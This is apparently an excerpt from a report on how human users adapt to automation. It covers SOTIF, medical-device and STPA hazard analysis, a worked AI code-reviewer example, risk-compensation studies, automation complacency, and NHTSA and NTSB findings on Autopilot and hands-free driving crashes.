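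This is good evidence that engineers in the industry knew about the problem, but weaker evidence about what the standard requires. The code puts the question on skill under human factors, not SOTIF, and focuses on levels 3 and 4, where drivers do not have to watch constantly. It was also written before the 2022 standard came out. The SOTIF process can cover gradual change in users, but developers have to think of it themselves.

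Much of the work on human factors in SOTIF deals with shorter episodes. *SOTIF the Human Factor* (2019) pointed out that foreseeable misuse is a matter for human factors engineering, but the annex on it in the 2019 specification was about three pages long. ISO's 2021 draft had more than 170 pages, of which about three covered the method for deriving misuse scenarios.

*Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) turned that method into a simulator test. A car changing lanes on a motorway reaches a stretch without lane markings and asks the driver to take over. The driver may misread the situation or choose the wrong response, and therefore take over late or steer too little. The paper demonstrated the set-up but did not evaluate how well it prevents misuse. A test with a single takeover request also cannot show how a driver's behaviour changes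 after many uneventful drives.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues applied SOTIF to mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about what the car is doing or can do. They trace it to misperceiving the car's behaviour, not knowing how the system works, or misjudging what this means for safety. All three involve false beliefs, but a driver can know exactly what the car cannot do and still stop paying attention. Some technical work, such as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing AI in driving systems, excludes foreseeable misuse by users from its scope.

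*L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* found that people who used automated driving on several drives got used to it and came to trust it, which is a reason to look at longer periods. The study recommended more research on both short-term and long-term adaptation.

### Medical devices: normal use can be hazardous

ISO 14971 (2019), the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses the wider, general definition of a hazard, which does not require the device to behave dangerously. Manufacturers must identify known and foreseeable hazards in normal and fault conditions, for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They then describe how events could lead from a hazard to someone being exposed to it. After release, they collect information from the device's use in practice and check whether it reveals hazards they had missed.

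A vendor of colonoscopy software could record loss of skill in this format without claiming that anything went wrong:

- Hazard: doctors get less practice at finding growths themselves.
- Sequence of events: a doctor works with the software for months, then has to do without it for a day.
- Hazardous situation: the doctor examines a patient while less able to spot growths.
- Harm: the patient's cancer goes unnoticed until it is harder to treat.

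ISO 14971 covers hazards associated with the device, and the lack of practice results from using it. But because the harm happens while the device is switched off, a vendor could read "associated" narrowly and leave the entry out.

A companion standard on the use of medical devices, IEC 62366-1 (2015), defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Normal use includes both correct use and use errors. Abnormal use covers only deliberate violations that no reasonable interface design could prevent. A nurse who overlooks an alarm has therefore made a use error in normal use, whereas ISO 21448 would class a similar lapse by a driver as misuse. The medical wording makes it harder for a manufacturer to deny responsibility for ordinary inattention.

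IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to test their interfaces with users during development and again at the end. These tests are good at finding what new users get wrong. They are less likely to find a problem that takes months to develop, such as a doctor slowly losing the ability to spot growths. This can happen even when the doctor carries out every step correctly and so makes no use error.

### STPA: people as controllers

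Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control and not only as the result of broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and John Thomas (2018) divides the analysis into four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, with the commands that go out and the feedback that comes back.
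3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why a controller might do this.

People appear in the diagram as controllers, just as software does. Every controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and feedback keeps the model up to date. A driver's model includes beliefs about what the car can detect. If the car handles a thousand stationary vehicles correctly, the driver becomes more confident that it always will, and nothing corrects this belief until the car misses one. The analyst can record the belief as a cause of late braking without deciding whether the driver misused the car.

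ISO suggests STPA for finding triggering conditions and illustrates it in an annex. A German study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), applied STPA to an autonomous vehicle to check whether it suits this purpose. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* calls the method promising but in need of adaptation, partly because terms such as "loss" have a more specific meaning in STPA than in the ISO standard.

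STPA is better suited to gradual change than the SOTIF process because analysts using it examine what people believe and how they came to believe it. But its diagram shows the system at one moment, so analysts still have to consider how the system will look later. Even a driver who understands the car's limits may get bored or lose the skill to recover from a skid. Analysts can include this as a decline in how the controller decides and acts, but STPA gives no probabilities, and they need evidence from elsewhere about how quickly people decline.

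### Testing a model without its users

Much AI safety testing does not consider particular users. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call safety work on a general-purpose model "upstream" and the analysis of a product in its setting "downstream". AI companies typically test upstream for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, while traditional safety engineers work downstream. They would set different requirements for the same humanoid robot in a care home, where it must limit its force around frail people, and in a factory, where maintenance staff must be able to disable its autonomy before starting work.

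McDermid and colleagues compare upstream testing to SOTIF because both concern what a system does when it works. The comparison is limited, because a SOTIF analysis covers a specified function in a vehicle, usually with a driver, while a capability test may involve no setting or user. They argue that nobody can assess a capability's benefit or risk without knowing the application. Safety engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while in some tests of AI safeguards, tens of percent of attacks have succeeded. The acceptable rate in either case depends on the use.

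McDermid and colleagues suggest using hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to link upstream tests of a model with the analysis of hazards in a given application. HAZOP uses prompts such as "omission" (something is missing), "commission" (something happens when it should not), "too much" and "other than". The tests would supply the model's known weaknesses, and analysts would ask what each could lead to in that application. For example, if a model copes badly with conditions that differ from its training data, the developers of a self-driving car trained in France should check whether German road signs differ in ways that matter. McDermid and colleagues say that this approach needs more research, and that analysts could not do it by hand at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI.

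Their proposal would help with many hazards, but it starts from deviations in the model, and the model may not deviate at all when a user's attention fades. Someone also has to apply the same prompts to users, asking what happens if they omit a check or approve too much.

### A worked example: an AI code reviewer

Suppose a software company uses an AI code reviewer. Whenever a programmer or a code-writing AI proposes a change, the reviewer reads it and either comments or approves. An engineer then reads the change and confirms the approval before the change goes live, as the provider's instructions require. The AI reviewer stays the same for a year, and nobody breaks a rule.

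The table gives an invented example of the hazards an analyst might list for the first day and for a year later. The later entries are suspicions that still need testing.

| What could go wrong | Day 1 | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves a faulty change | It misses some defects that involve two programs interacting. The engineer reads closely and catches many of them. | It misses the same defects. The engineer reads every change, but quickly, because approvals are nearly always right. |
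| The reviewer makes no comment on code it handles badly | The engineer is unsure what the silence means and checks. | The engineer takes silence as a sign that the code is sound. |
| The reviewer raises false alarms | The engineer looks into each one and loses time. | The engineer dismisses familiar warnings, including some that are correct. |
| The code-writing AI and the reviewer share a weakness | Both overlook the same type of defect. The engineer provides an independent check. | The engineer has got used to the AI's style and notices less that is wrong with it. |
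| The reviewer is unavailable | Engineers review by hand, as they did last week. | Experienced engineers are out of practice, and new ones have never reviewed without help. |
| Programmers rely on the review | They test their changes as carefully as before. | They test less and submit larger changes. |
| An urgent repair requires knowledge of the whole program | Engineers know the program from years of reviewing it. | Fewer engineers can explain how its parts fit together, so repairs take longer. |
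| Managers misread the statistics | There are none yet. | Engineers confirm 99% of approvals, and managers take this as proof that the reviewer is accurate. |

An analysis modelled on SOTIF would easily find the missed defects, the silence and the false alarms, because each involves something the reviewer does or fails to do. It could treat a hurried confirmation as indirect misuse if the instructions say how carefully to read. It doesn't obviously cover programmers who test less or engineers who no longer know the program. The wider definition in ISO 14971 would cover both, although that standard is for medical devices. STPA would most likely find the misread statistics, because it involves examining what feedback managers get and what they conclude from it. In STPA, confirming an approval is a command, and a 99% confirmation rate can mean either that the reviewer is excellent or that nobody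 is checking.

McDermid and colleagues call the weakness shared by the two AI systems a common mode failure, in which two parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. They raise it as an objection to using one AI model to validate another, since models with the same training data are likely to have similar limitations.

The effects of several of these changes can multiply. The number of serious defects that go live each month is the product of the number of code changes, the share with a serious defect, the share of those defects that the reviewer misses, and the share of the missed ones that the engineer also misses. Suppose that on day 1 there are 1,000 code changes a month, 4% have a serious defect, the reviewer misses 10% of these, and the engineer misses 25% of what is left, so one defect a month goes live. A year later there are 1,500 code changes a month, 6% have a serious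 defect because programmers test less, the reviewer still misses 10%, and the engineer misses 60% of what is left, so more than five defects a month go live.

The engineer's share is easy to misjudge because it applies to defects the reviewer missed, which may be harder to spot than average.

To fill in the column for a year later, an analyst can list what each human task depends on, such as attention, skill, knowledge or time, and then ask how a year of ordinary use would affect each. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* notes that failures usually blamed on human error may come from wrong assumptions in the design. Writing these assumptions down makes it possible to check them, and Leveson and Thomas recommend using them to choose early warning signs. Here one assumption is that engineers take enough time to understand a change. If the average confirmation drops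 from four minutes to 40 seconds while the changes get longer, the company should find out why before a serious defect gets through.

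## Checking whether people take more risk because they feel safer

In the code-review example, programmers test their changes less because they expect the reviewer to catch mistakes. Taking more risk in this way is usually called "risk compensation". Most of the research is about cars and bicycles, and researchers still disagree about how large the effect is.

### From better brakes to a target level of risk

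Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, described a driver as comparing the space ahead that is safe to drive into with the distance needed to stop. They argued in a footnote that better brakes do not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new, shorter stopping distance and keeps the same ratio of safe space to stopping distance.

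The economist Sam Peltzman came to a similar view of safety laws. In 1966 the US government began to require seat belts and other safety equipment in cars. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalled that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit". In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) attributed this to drivers having less reason to be careful when a crash would do them less harm. According to a literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), he also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

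*The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982) argues that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that people are willing to accept. In the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), Wilde compares this level to the setting on a thermostat. On this theory, drivers who feel safer than they need to will speed up or take less care until their risk per hour on the road returns to that level. Only measures that make people want more safety, such as rewards for driving without accidents, would then have a lasting effect.

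Wilde's best-known example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend as drivers found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people respond to the danger they perceive, but weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. The switch did not permanently change how dangerous the roads were, so almost any theory would predict a return to normal.

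A 1990 OECD report used the broader term "behavioural adaptation", which it defined as behaviour that may follow a change to the road system and that those who made the change did not intend. The term applies whatever the motive. Vaa (2013) gives the example of street lighting, which reduces accidents in the dark but also attracts more women and older people to drive.

The weak claim about risk compensation is that people give up some of the safety they gain. The strong claim is that they give up all of it, which Wilde's theory implies and Peltzman's figures seemed to support. If only the weak claim is true, a safeguard is still worth having, though it does less than its designers expected.

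### How much extra risk cancels the gain

Suppose a device cuts risk by a fraction r as long as behaviour stays the same, and people then behave in a way that raises risk by a fraction b. The net risk, as a share of the original risk, is:

(1 − r)(1 + b)

The gain is gone when this equals 1, which happens at b = r/(1 − r). If the device cuts risk by 20%, the break-even point is a 25% rise, because 0.80 × 1.25 = 1. The more effective the device, the harder it is for people to cancel its benefit:

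| Risk reduction at fixed behaviour (r) | Rise in risk that cancels it (b) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, uses another formula for the same comparison, which has the advantage of allowing for any response. The actual safety gain is (1 + f) times the gain that engineers expected. If f is 0, behaviour has made no difference, and if it is −1, the gain has disappeared. Below −1 the measure does net harm, and above 0 people have become more careful. In the example above, a behavioural rise of 10% leaves a net risk of 0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88, so the gain is 12% instead of the expected 20%, and f is −0.4.

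Both b and r refer to risk, so evaluators must convert a change in behaviour into a change in risk before using it. For example, a driver who goes 10% faster has 21% more kinetic energy to lose in a crash and may also be more likely to crash.

The formula must also be applied separately to people the device does not protect. A seat belt does nothing for pedestrians, so for them r is zero and the net risk is 1 + b. In the example with a 10% rise, drivers are 12% safer, but pedestrians face 10% more risk from them. An AI safeguard that protects the user but not the user's customers could shift risk in the same way.

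Finally, the result is a risk per kilometre, hour or task, but people may do more of the activity once it is safer. Wilde imagines smokers responding to a cigarette that is half as deadly by smoking twice as much, which leaves their overall risk unchanged.

### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. In 1986 a German researcher, Langwieder, predicted that severe crashes in Germany would fall by 10% to 15% if every car had ABS. By the formula above, drivers would cancel that gain if their behaviour raised the risk by 11% to 18%.

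In the best-known test, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986, according to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drivers with ABS went faster, took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately, Vrolix reports. They also got into more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

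Random assignment makes this strong evidence that ABS changed how people drove, because reckless drivers could not choose the cars with better brakes. It is much weaker evidence that the whole benefit disappeared, because a study of a single fleet can easily miss a real improvement. Researchers need about 600 accidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall in accidents. Evans notes that the accidents ABS seemed to cause were less severe than the ones it prevented, and concludes that ABS reduced harm, but by less than expected.

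In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without it. At 80 km/h, that is about 13 metres closer. The researchers found no difference in speed, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to go as fast as they liked. The researchers did not assign the cars at random, so drivers who like to follow closely may have been more likely to have ABS.

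Private drivers may respond differently. The US regulator NHTSA measured the speeds of cars on ordinary roads and found no sign that drivers with ABS went faster. It concluded that drivers were not adapting to ABS in real traffic, and that adaptation could not explain an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes. However, a study of speed could not have detected the change seen in Oslo, where drivers followed more closely but did not go faster.

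Accident statistics can also suggest risk compensation where there is none. Vrolix describes an analysis by Evans and Gerrish of crashes in five US states. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because a car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time to react. This could happen even if nobody drove less carefully. On dry roads, though, cars with ABS were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead, which is harder to explain without riskier driving.

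### The evidence against full compensation

Seat belts are a demanding test of the strong claim because they are so effective. Vrolix cites estimates that a belt cuts the risk of death for people in the front seats by 40% to 50%. To cancel this benefit, a driver who starts wearing one would have to become 67% to 100% more likely to get into a deadly crash.

Most of the evidence does not suggest that people compensate for feeling safer by taking more risk. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use from across the United States and found that wearing belts reduced traffic deaths overall. They found no significant support for compensation, although belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated. Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Effects of Mandatory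 Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, reports that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

Direct observation in Newfoundland also found no sign that drivers took more risk after a seat belt law. When the province made belts compulsory, their use rose from 16% to 77%. Researchers compared drivers there with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, and looked at speed, following distance, behaviour at amber lights and left turns across traffic. The changes were similar in both provinces, except that drivers in Newfoundland slowed down on expressways. Evans estimates that f for belt laws is between −0.1 and 0.2, and suggests that fastening a belt may remind people that they could crash.

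Some evidence suggests that people do take more risk when they feel safer. Harvey and Durbin found that after Britain's 1983 seat belt law, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. In the Netherlands, Janssen had people who normally drove without a belt wear one on a motorway, and they drove faster. Vrolix describes both studies in a passage devoted to research that supports compensation, so they do not show how common such results are. Both results are also compatible with a large net benefit for people in cars.

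Later work has mostly not supported Peltzman's original result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other studies in which seat belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the benefit of the equipment was far larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's model to better data and found little or no compensation. Yet Garbacz later reported that people did compensate for seat belts in New Zealand and the United States. Conclusions from national statistics evidently depend a lot on the data and the model.

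Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) tried to avoid this problem by studying individual drivers. They found that airbags and ABS had no significant effect on safety, which is some of the best evidence for the strong claim. But there may still be an effect that is small or hard to measure, and the result covers only those two devices.

The strong claim fails as a general law. Evans points out that deaths per kilometre in the United States were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde would reply that the target level of risk applies per hour or per head, not per kilometre, but Evans answers that converting the figures cannot remove so large a difference. A deeper problem is that nobody has a good way to measure the target independently of the accidents it is supposed to explain, so if accidents fall and stay down, a supporter of the theory can always say that the target must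 have changed.

The evidence on bicycle helmets is similar. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, people with helmets cycled more safely, but this may be because careful people are more likely to buy one. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, describes an attempt to adjust the estimated benefit of helmets for possible risk compensation. The adjustment made almost no difference.

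Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave people an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. This avoided the problem that people who choose to wear helmets may differ from those who don't. Those given the helmet took more risk in a laboratory task, although it could not protect them from anything there. The result is evidence that feeling safer might lead people to take more risk, but the experiment did not test how people ride bicycles.

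### When people are likely to compensate

The results for ABS and seat belts differ so much that a single average for all safety measures would be of little use. Vrolix describes a checklist by Hedlund and a longer one by Elvik. Together, they suggest that people are likely to take more risk if they notice the protection, gain something from riskier behaviour and are free to change what they do.

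Evans knew of no case in which road users had responded measurably to a safety measure they could not see. Steel beams inside car doors are one such hidden measure, since most drivers do not know whether their car has them. Drivers notice improved brakes every time they use them, whereas a seat belt makes no difference to an ordinary journey. Vaa was puzzled that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, seems to reduce nearly all types of accident, unlike ABS. Stability control rarely acts in normal driving, so drivers have little chance to get used to it, which may help explain the difference.

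People can also take more risk in response to a safeguard that barely protects them. If it doesn't reduce risk at all, any extra risk they take leaves them less safe than before. In a study that Evans describes, Herms counted accidents at 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones over five years. Relative to the number of people crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted ones. The paint may have made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful, although planners may also have painted the more dangerous crossings first.

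Taxi drivers meet the second condition, a gain from taking risk, because they can earn more by arriving sooner. Racing drivers gain even more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Casualties stayed about the same, so complete compensation seems possible when the rewards are high enough.

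Some people respond much more than others. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* combined a year of Israeli data on speeding tickets with records of which cars had any of three safety systems. Cars with the systems got more speeding tickets than cars without them, but only among cars that had also got parking tickets, which the researchers used as a sign that the driver tends to break rules. The data cannot show whether the systems caused the speeding.

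People's freedom to change their behavior matters because those who want to take more risk may be unable to. For example, dense traffic around Oslo may have kept taxi drivers from speeding while still letting them follow more closely.

We can use these conditions to make a first guess about whether an AI product will lead people to take more risk. A programmer whose AI agent can undo its changes meets all three, because the programmer knows about the undo function, saves time by handing over bigger jobs and can decide how much to hand over. By contrast, a filter that silently blocks dangerous requests on the provider's servers is unlikely to make an ordinary user less careful.

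### How to test for it before release

In early trials of ABS, test drivers drove at a set speed and then braked, and the cars stopped in a shorter distance on wet roads. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, such trials led to overly optimistic predictions. The trials measured r while keeping b at zero. A benchmark that gives an AI agent a fixed set of tasks has the same limitation, because real users can choose harder tasks once they trust the safeguards.

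To estimate both numbers, evaluators can vary the safeguard separately from what users know about it. Suppose a company wants to add automatic backups to an AI agent that edits files. It sets up practice accounts in which nothing of value can be lost, and randomly divides users into three groups. The figures are invented:

| Group | Serious losses per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| No backups, and users know it | 20 |
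| Backups run, but users believe there are none | 16 |
| Backups run, and users know it | 19 |

The first two groups behave alike, so the difference between them gives r = 20%. The last two have the same protection, so the difference between them gives b = 19/16 − 1, or about 19%. This is below the break-even point of 25%, but the change in behaviour has removed three quarters of the expected gain. A test without the second group would have shown a 5% improvement, but not whether the safeguard was weak or was good but changed people's behaviour. The company should tell participants afterwards that it misled some of them.

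Evaluators can then test each of the three conditions:

- **Do users notice the protection?** After a few sessions, ask them what it would catch and compare their answers with what it really catches. Then make it more or less prominent on the screen and see whether their behaviour changes.
- **Do they gain from taking more risk?** Pay for finished work, set a realistic deadline and deduct something for serious errors. Repeat the test with higher and lower pay. Volunteers who gain nothing by hurrying will probably look more careful than real users.
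- **Are they free to change?** Let users choose how large a task to hand over, which permissions to grant and whether to run their own tests. Record these choices, then restrict one of them and see whether the risk moves elsewhere.

An old driving experiment, which didn't require any crashes, is a good model for this kind of check. Evans and Herman asked people in a stationary car to judge the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an approaching one. The same people did this with their car's normal acceleration and with reduced acceleration, after practising with each. The better acceleration gave them an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps.

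A test is more likely to detect this effect if the same people use the system with and without the safety feature. In a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller, the drivers who sped up with a seat belt were those who had first driven without one, perhaps because they could feel the difference. Evaluators should vary the order, since people also speed up as they gain practice.

Evaluators should also measure several kinds of behaviour. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes found that people in a driving simulator more than made up for a change in risk, but only on some measures. A user of an AI agent might read its work as carefully as before but give it access to more important files. To estimate the risk from such choices, evaluators can rerun the tasks users chose in a safe copy of the system and count the failures.

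A single session may be too short to show whether people take more risk. Janssen followed up the drivers who had started to wear seat belts and found that they continued to drive faster and closer to other cars. Evaluators should therefore repeat the measurements after several weeks. They should also report results for the users who took the most risk at the start, as well as for the average user.

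Tests of adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, have had mixed results. In a simulator, Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis found that people drove faster with it and at times followed more closely. Stanton and colleagues found no difference in speed or following distance. A third of their drivers crashed when the system failed, but that is more a problem of attention than of deliberate risk-taking. Vrolix describes both studies, which date from the 1990s and used simpler systems than today's.

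None of these experiments measured people working with AI, so their results can't be used to set b for an AI product. Users can also check less without feeling safer, because the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe can come from too many requests. Comparing users who know about a safeguard with users who don't can separate this fatigue from the effect of feeling safer. If both groups check less as the weeks go by, the safeguard is probably not the reason.

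## Testing whether people still watch for errors

People's checking can weaken in two ways, which need different tests. In automation complacency, people shift their attention from a reliable system to something that seems to need it more. In automation bias, they rely on the machine's advice instead of checking for themselves, even when they are looking straight at the evidence.

Suppose an AI system copies prescriptions from doctors' letters into a pharmacy's computer, and a pharmacist checks each one. A complacent pharmacist only glances at the screen while answering the phone. A pharmacist with automation bias reads "50 mg" on the screen and accepts it, even though the letter open beside it shows "5 mg". This is an error of commission, because the pharmacist acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the AI doesn't warn that two drugs interact badly, and the pharmacist therefore assumes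 there is no problem.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

The classic experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulator had to steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some volunteers, the system handled a constant share of malfunctions, either about 56% or about 88%. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

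People caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when its reliability was constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

A test in which reviewers have nothing else to do will make them look more watchful than they are at work. The experiment is weaker evidence about how reliability itself affects attention, because the groups whose automation had constant reliability did badly whether that reliability was high or low. Even the more reliable automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, far more often than most products fail.

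### Advice that replaces a check

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested automation bias in another simulated flight task in 1999. People without a computer aid monitored better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not report. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. A manual's instruction to verify every output is therefore a poor safeguard, and so is a second reviewer who sees the same automated advice.

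Parasuraman and Manzey see automation bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both. Testers can still partly separate them. If people accept wrong advice in their first session, before they are used to the system, this points to automation bias. If they catch errors at first but miss more over the following weeks, especially when they are busy, complacency is the more likely cause.

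### When errors are rare

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the AI's prescriptions is wrong and the pharmacist checks 100 a day. An error then appears about every ten working days on average. The chance of seeing no errors in 20 working days is 0.999^2000, or about 14%.

In a year of 250 working days, the pharmacist meets about 25 errors. If the pharmacist misses half of them, that leaves about a dozen chances a year to practise catching one. The pharmacist learns of the missed errors only if a patient or doctor complains, and so can check poorly for a year without realising it.

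Careful checking also starts to seem like a waste of time, because someone who approved every prescription without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time. At one minute per prescription, the pharmacist does almost 17 hours of checking for every error that appears, and about 33 hours for every error caught if half slip past.

People also seem to miss more hazards when hazards are rare. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigation board, cites two experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the scenes contained a hazard, people reached 80% accuracy with clips of less than half a second. When only 1% of scenes did, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The comparison is loose because the first experiment adjusted clip length to keep accuracy at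 80%. The results also may not apply to reading a prescription, which takes longer than glancing at a road.

A less reliable AI would not necessarily be safer. If errors fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a pharmacist who stops checking lets all of them through, but that is more than before only if the pharmacist used to catch over 90% of errors. In general, more errors can get through after a k-fold drop only if people used to catch more than 1 − 1/k of them. For a twofold drop the threshold is 50%, so small improvements to a system that people supervise well are the most likely to let more errors through.

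### What drivers did, and how long they had

Driver-assistance systems provide the best record of what happens outside the laboratory. NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use, as NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

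| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

NHTSA also identified how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% they steered that late or not at all. An earlier fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, fits the same pattern. According to NHTSA, the lorry trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

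These figures do not show how often Autopilot users stop watching, because they leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time to avoid a crash. The crash rate is also uncertain, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

The NTSB's two investigations give more detail about individual drivers. In San Antonio in 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station, and looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

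A camera in the car tracked the driver's gaze, and the system alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for one second in total. But any glance of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the system's five-second timer, so it classed him as attentive and gave no further alert.

In Philadelphia a week later, another Mach-E driver hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and both of their drivers died. The cars had been visible for about five seconds. The driver had drunk alcohol and was probably looking at a phone. When NTSB investigators reproduced her position in a similar car, the system classified looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel as looking at the road.

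### What the agencies blamed on design

NHTSA concluded that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot very freely but only weakly checked whether they were paying attention. Autopilot's steering switched off if a driver steered a little by hand, while competing systems paused and then resumed, which made it easier for drivers to stay involved. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control.

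Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and had updated nearly 99% of them by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

The NTSB criticised Ford's attention monitor and objected that drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking while using the hands-free mode. It also objected that Ford's speed assistant let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. Ford designed the car's cruise control not to respond, above 65 mph, to vehicles it has never detected moving, because the company wanted to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system but does not mention this limit.

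A better monitor is possible. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars in Europe, checks whether a car alerts the driver when glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would probably have set off such an alert.

The NTSB report also cites research in which drivers multitasked considerably more with a manufacturer's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption. Systems that share the steering with the driver and keep less precisely to the center of the lane held drivers' attention better. Both findings fit the 1993 experiment, in which people watched automation more closely when its performance varied.

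### Why these crashes are hard to classify

Tesla's recall is titled "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". NHTSA also used the word, blaming "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes" on a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do (The Washington Times, 2024). Judged by the manual, "misuse" is the correct word.

NHTSA found that the drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's criteria for staying engaged. The San Antonio driver also met Ford's criteria for attentiveness. When a car monitors its driver's attention and gives no warning, the driver has some reason to think they are using it as intended. In practice, the manufacturer has then set two standards for intended use, and the one in the software is looser than the one in the manual.

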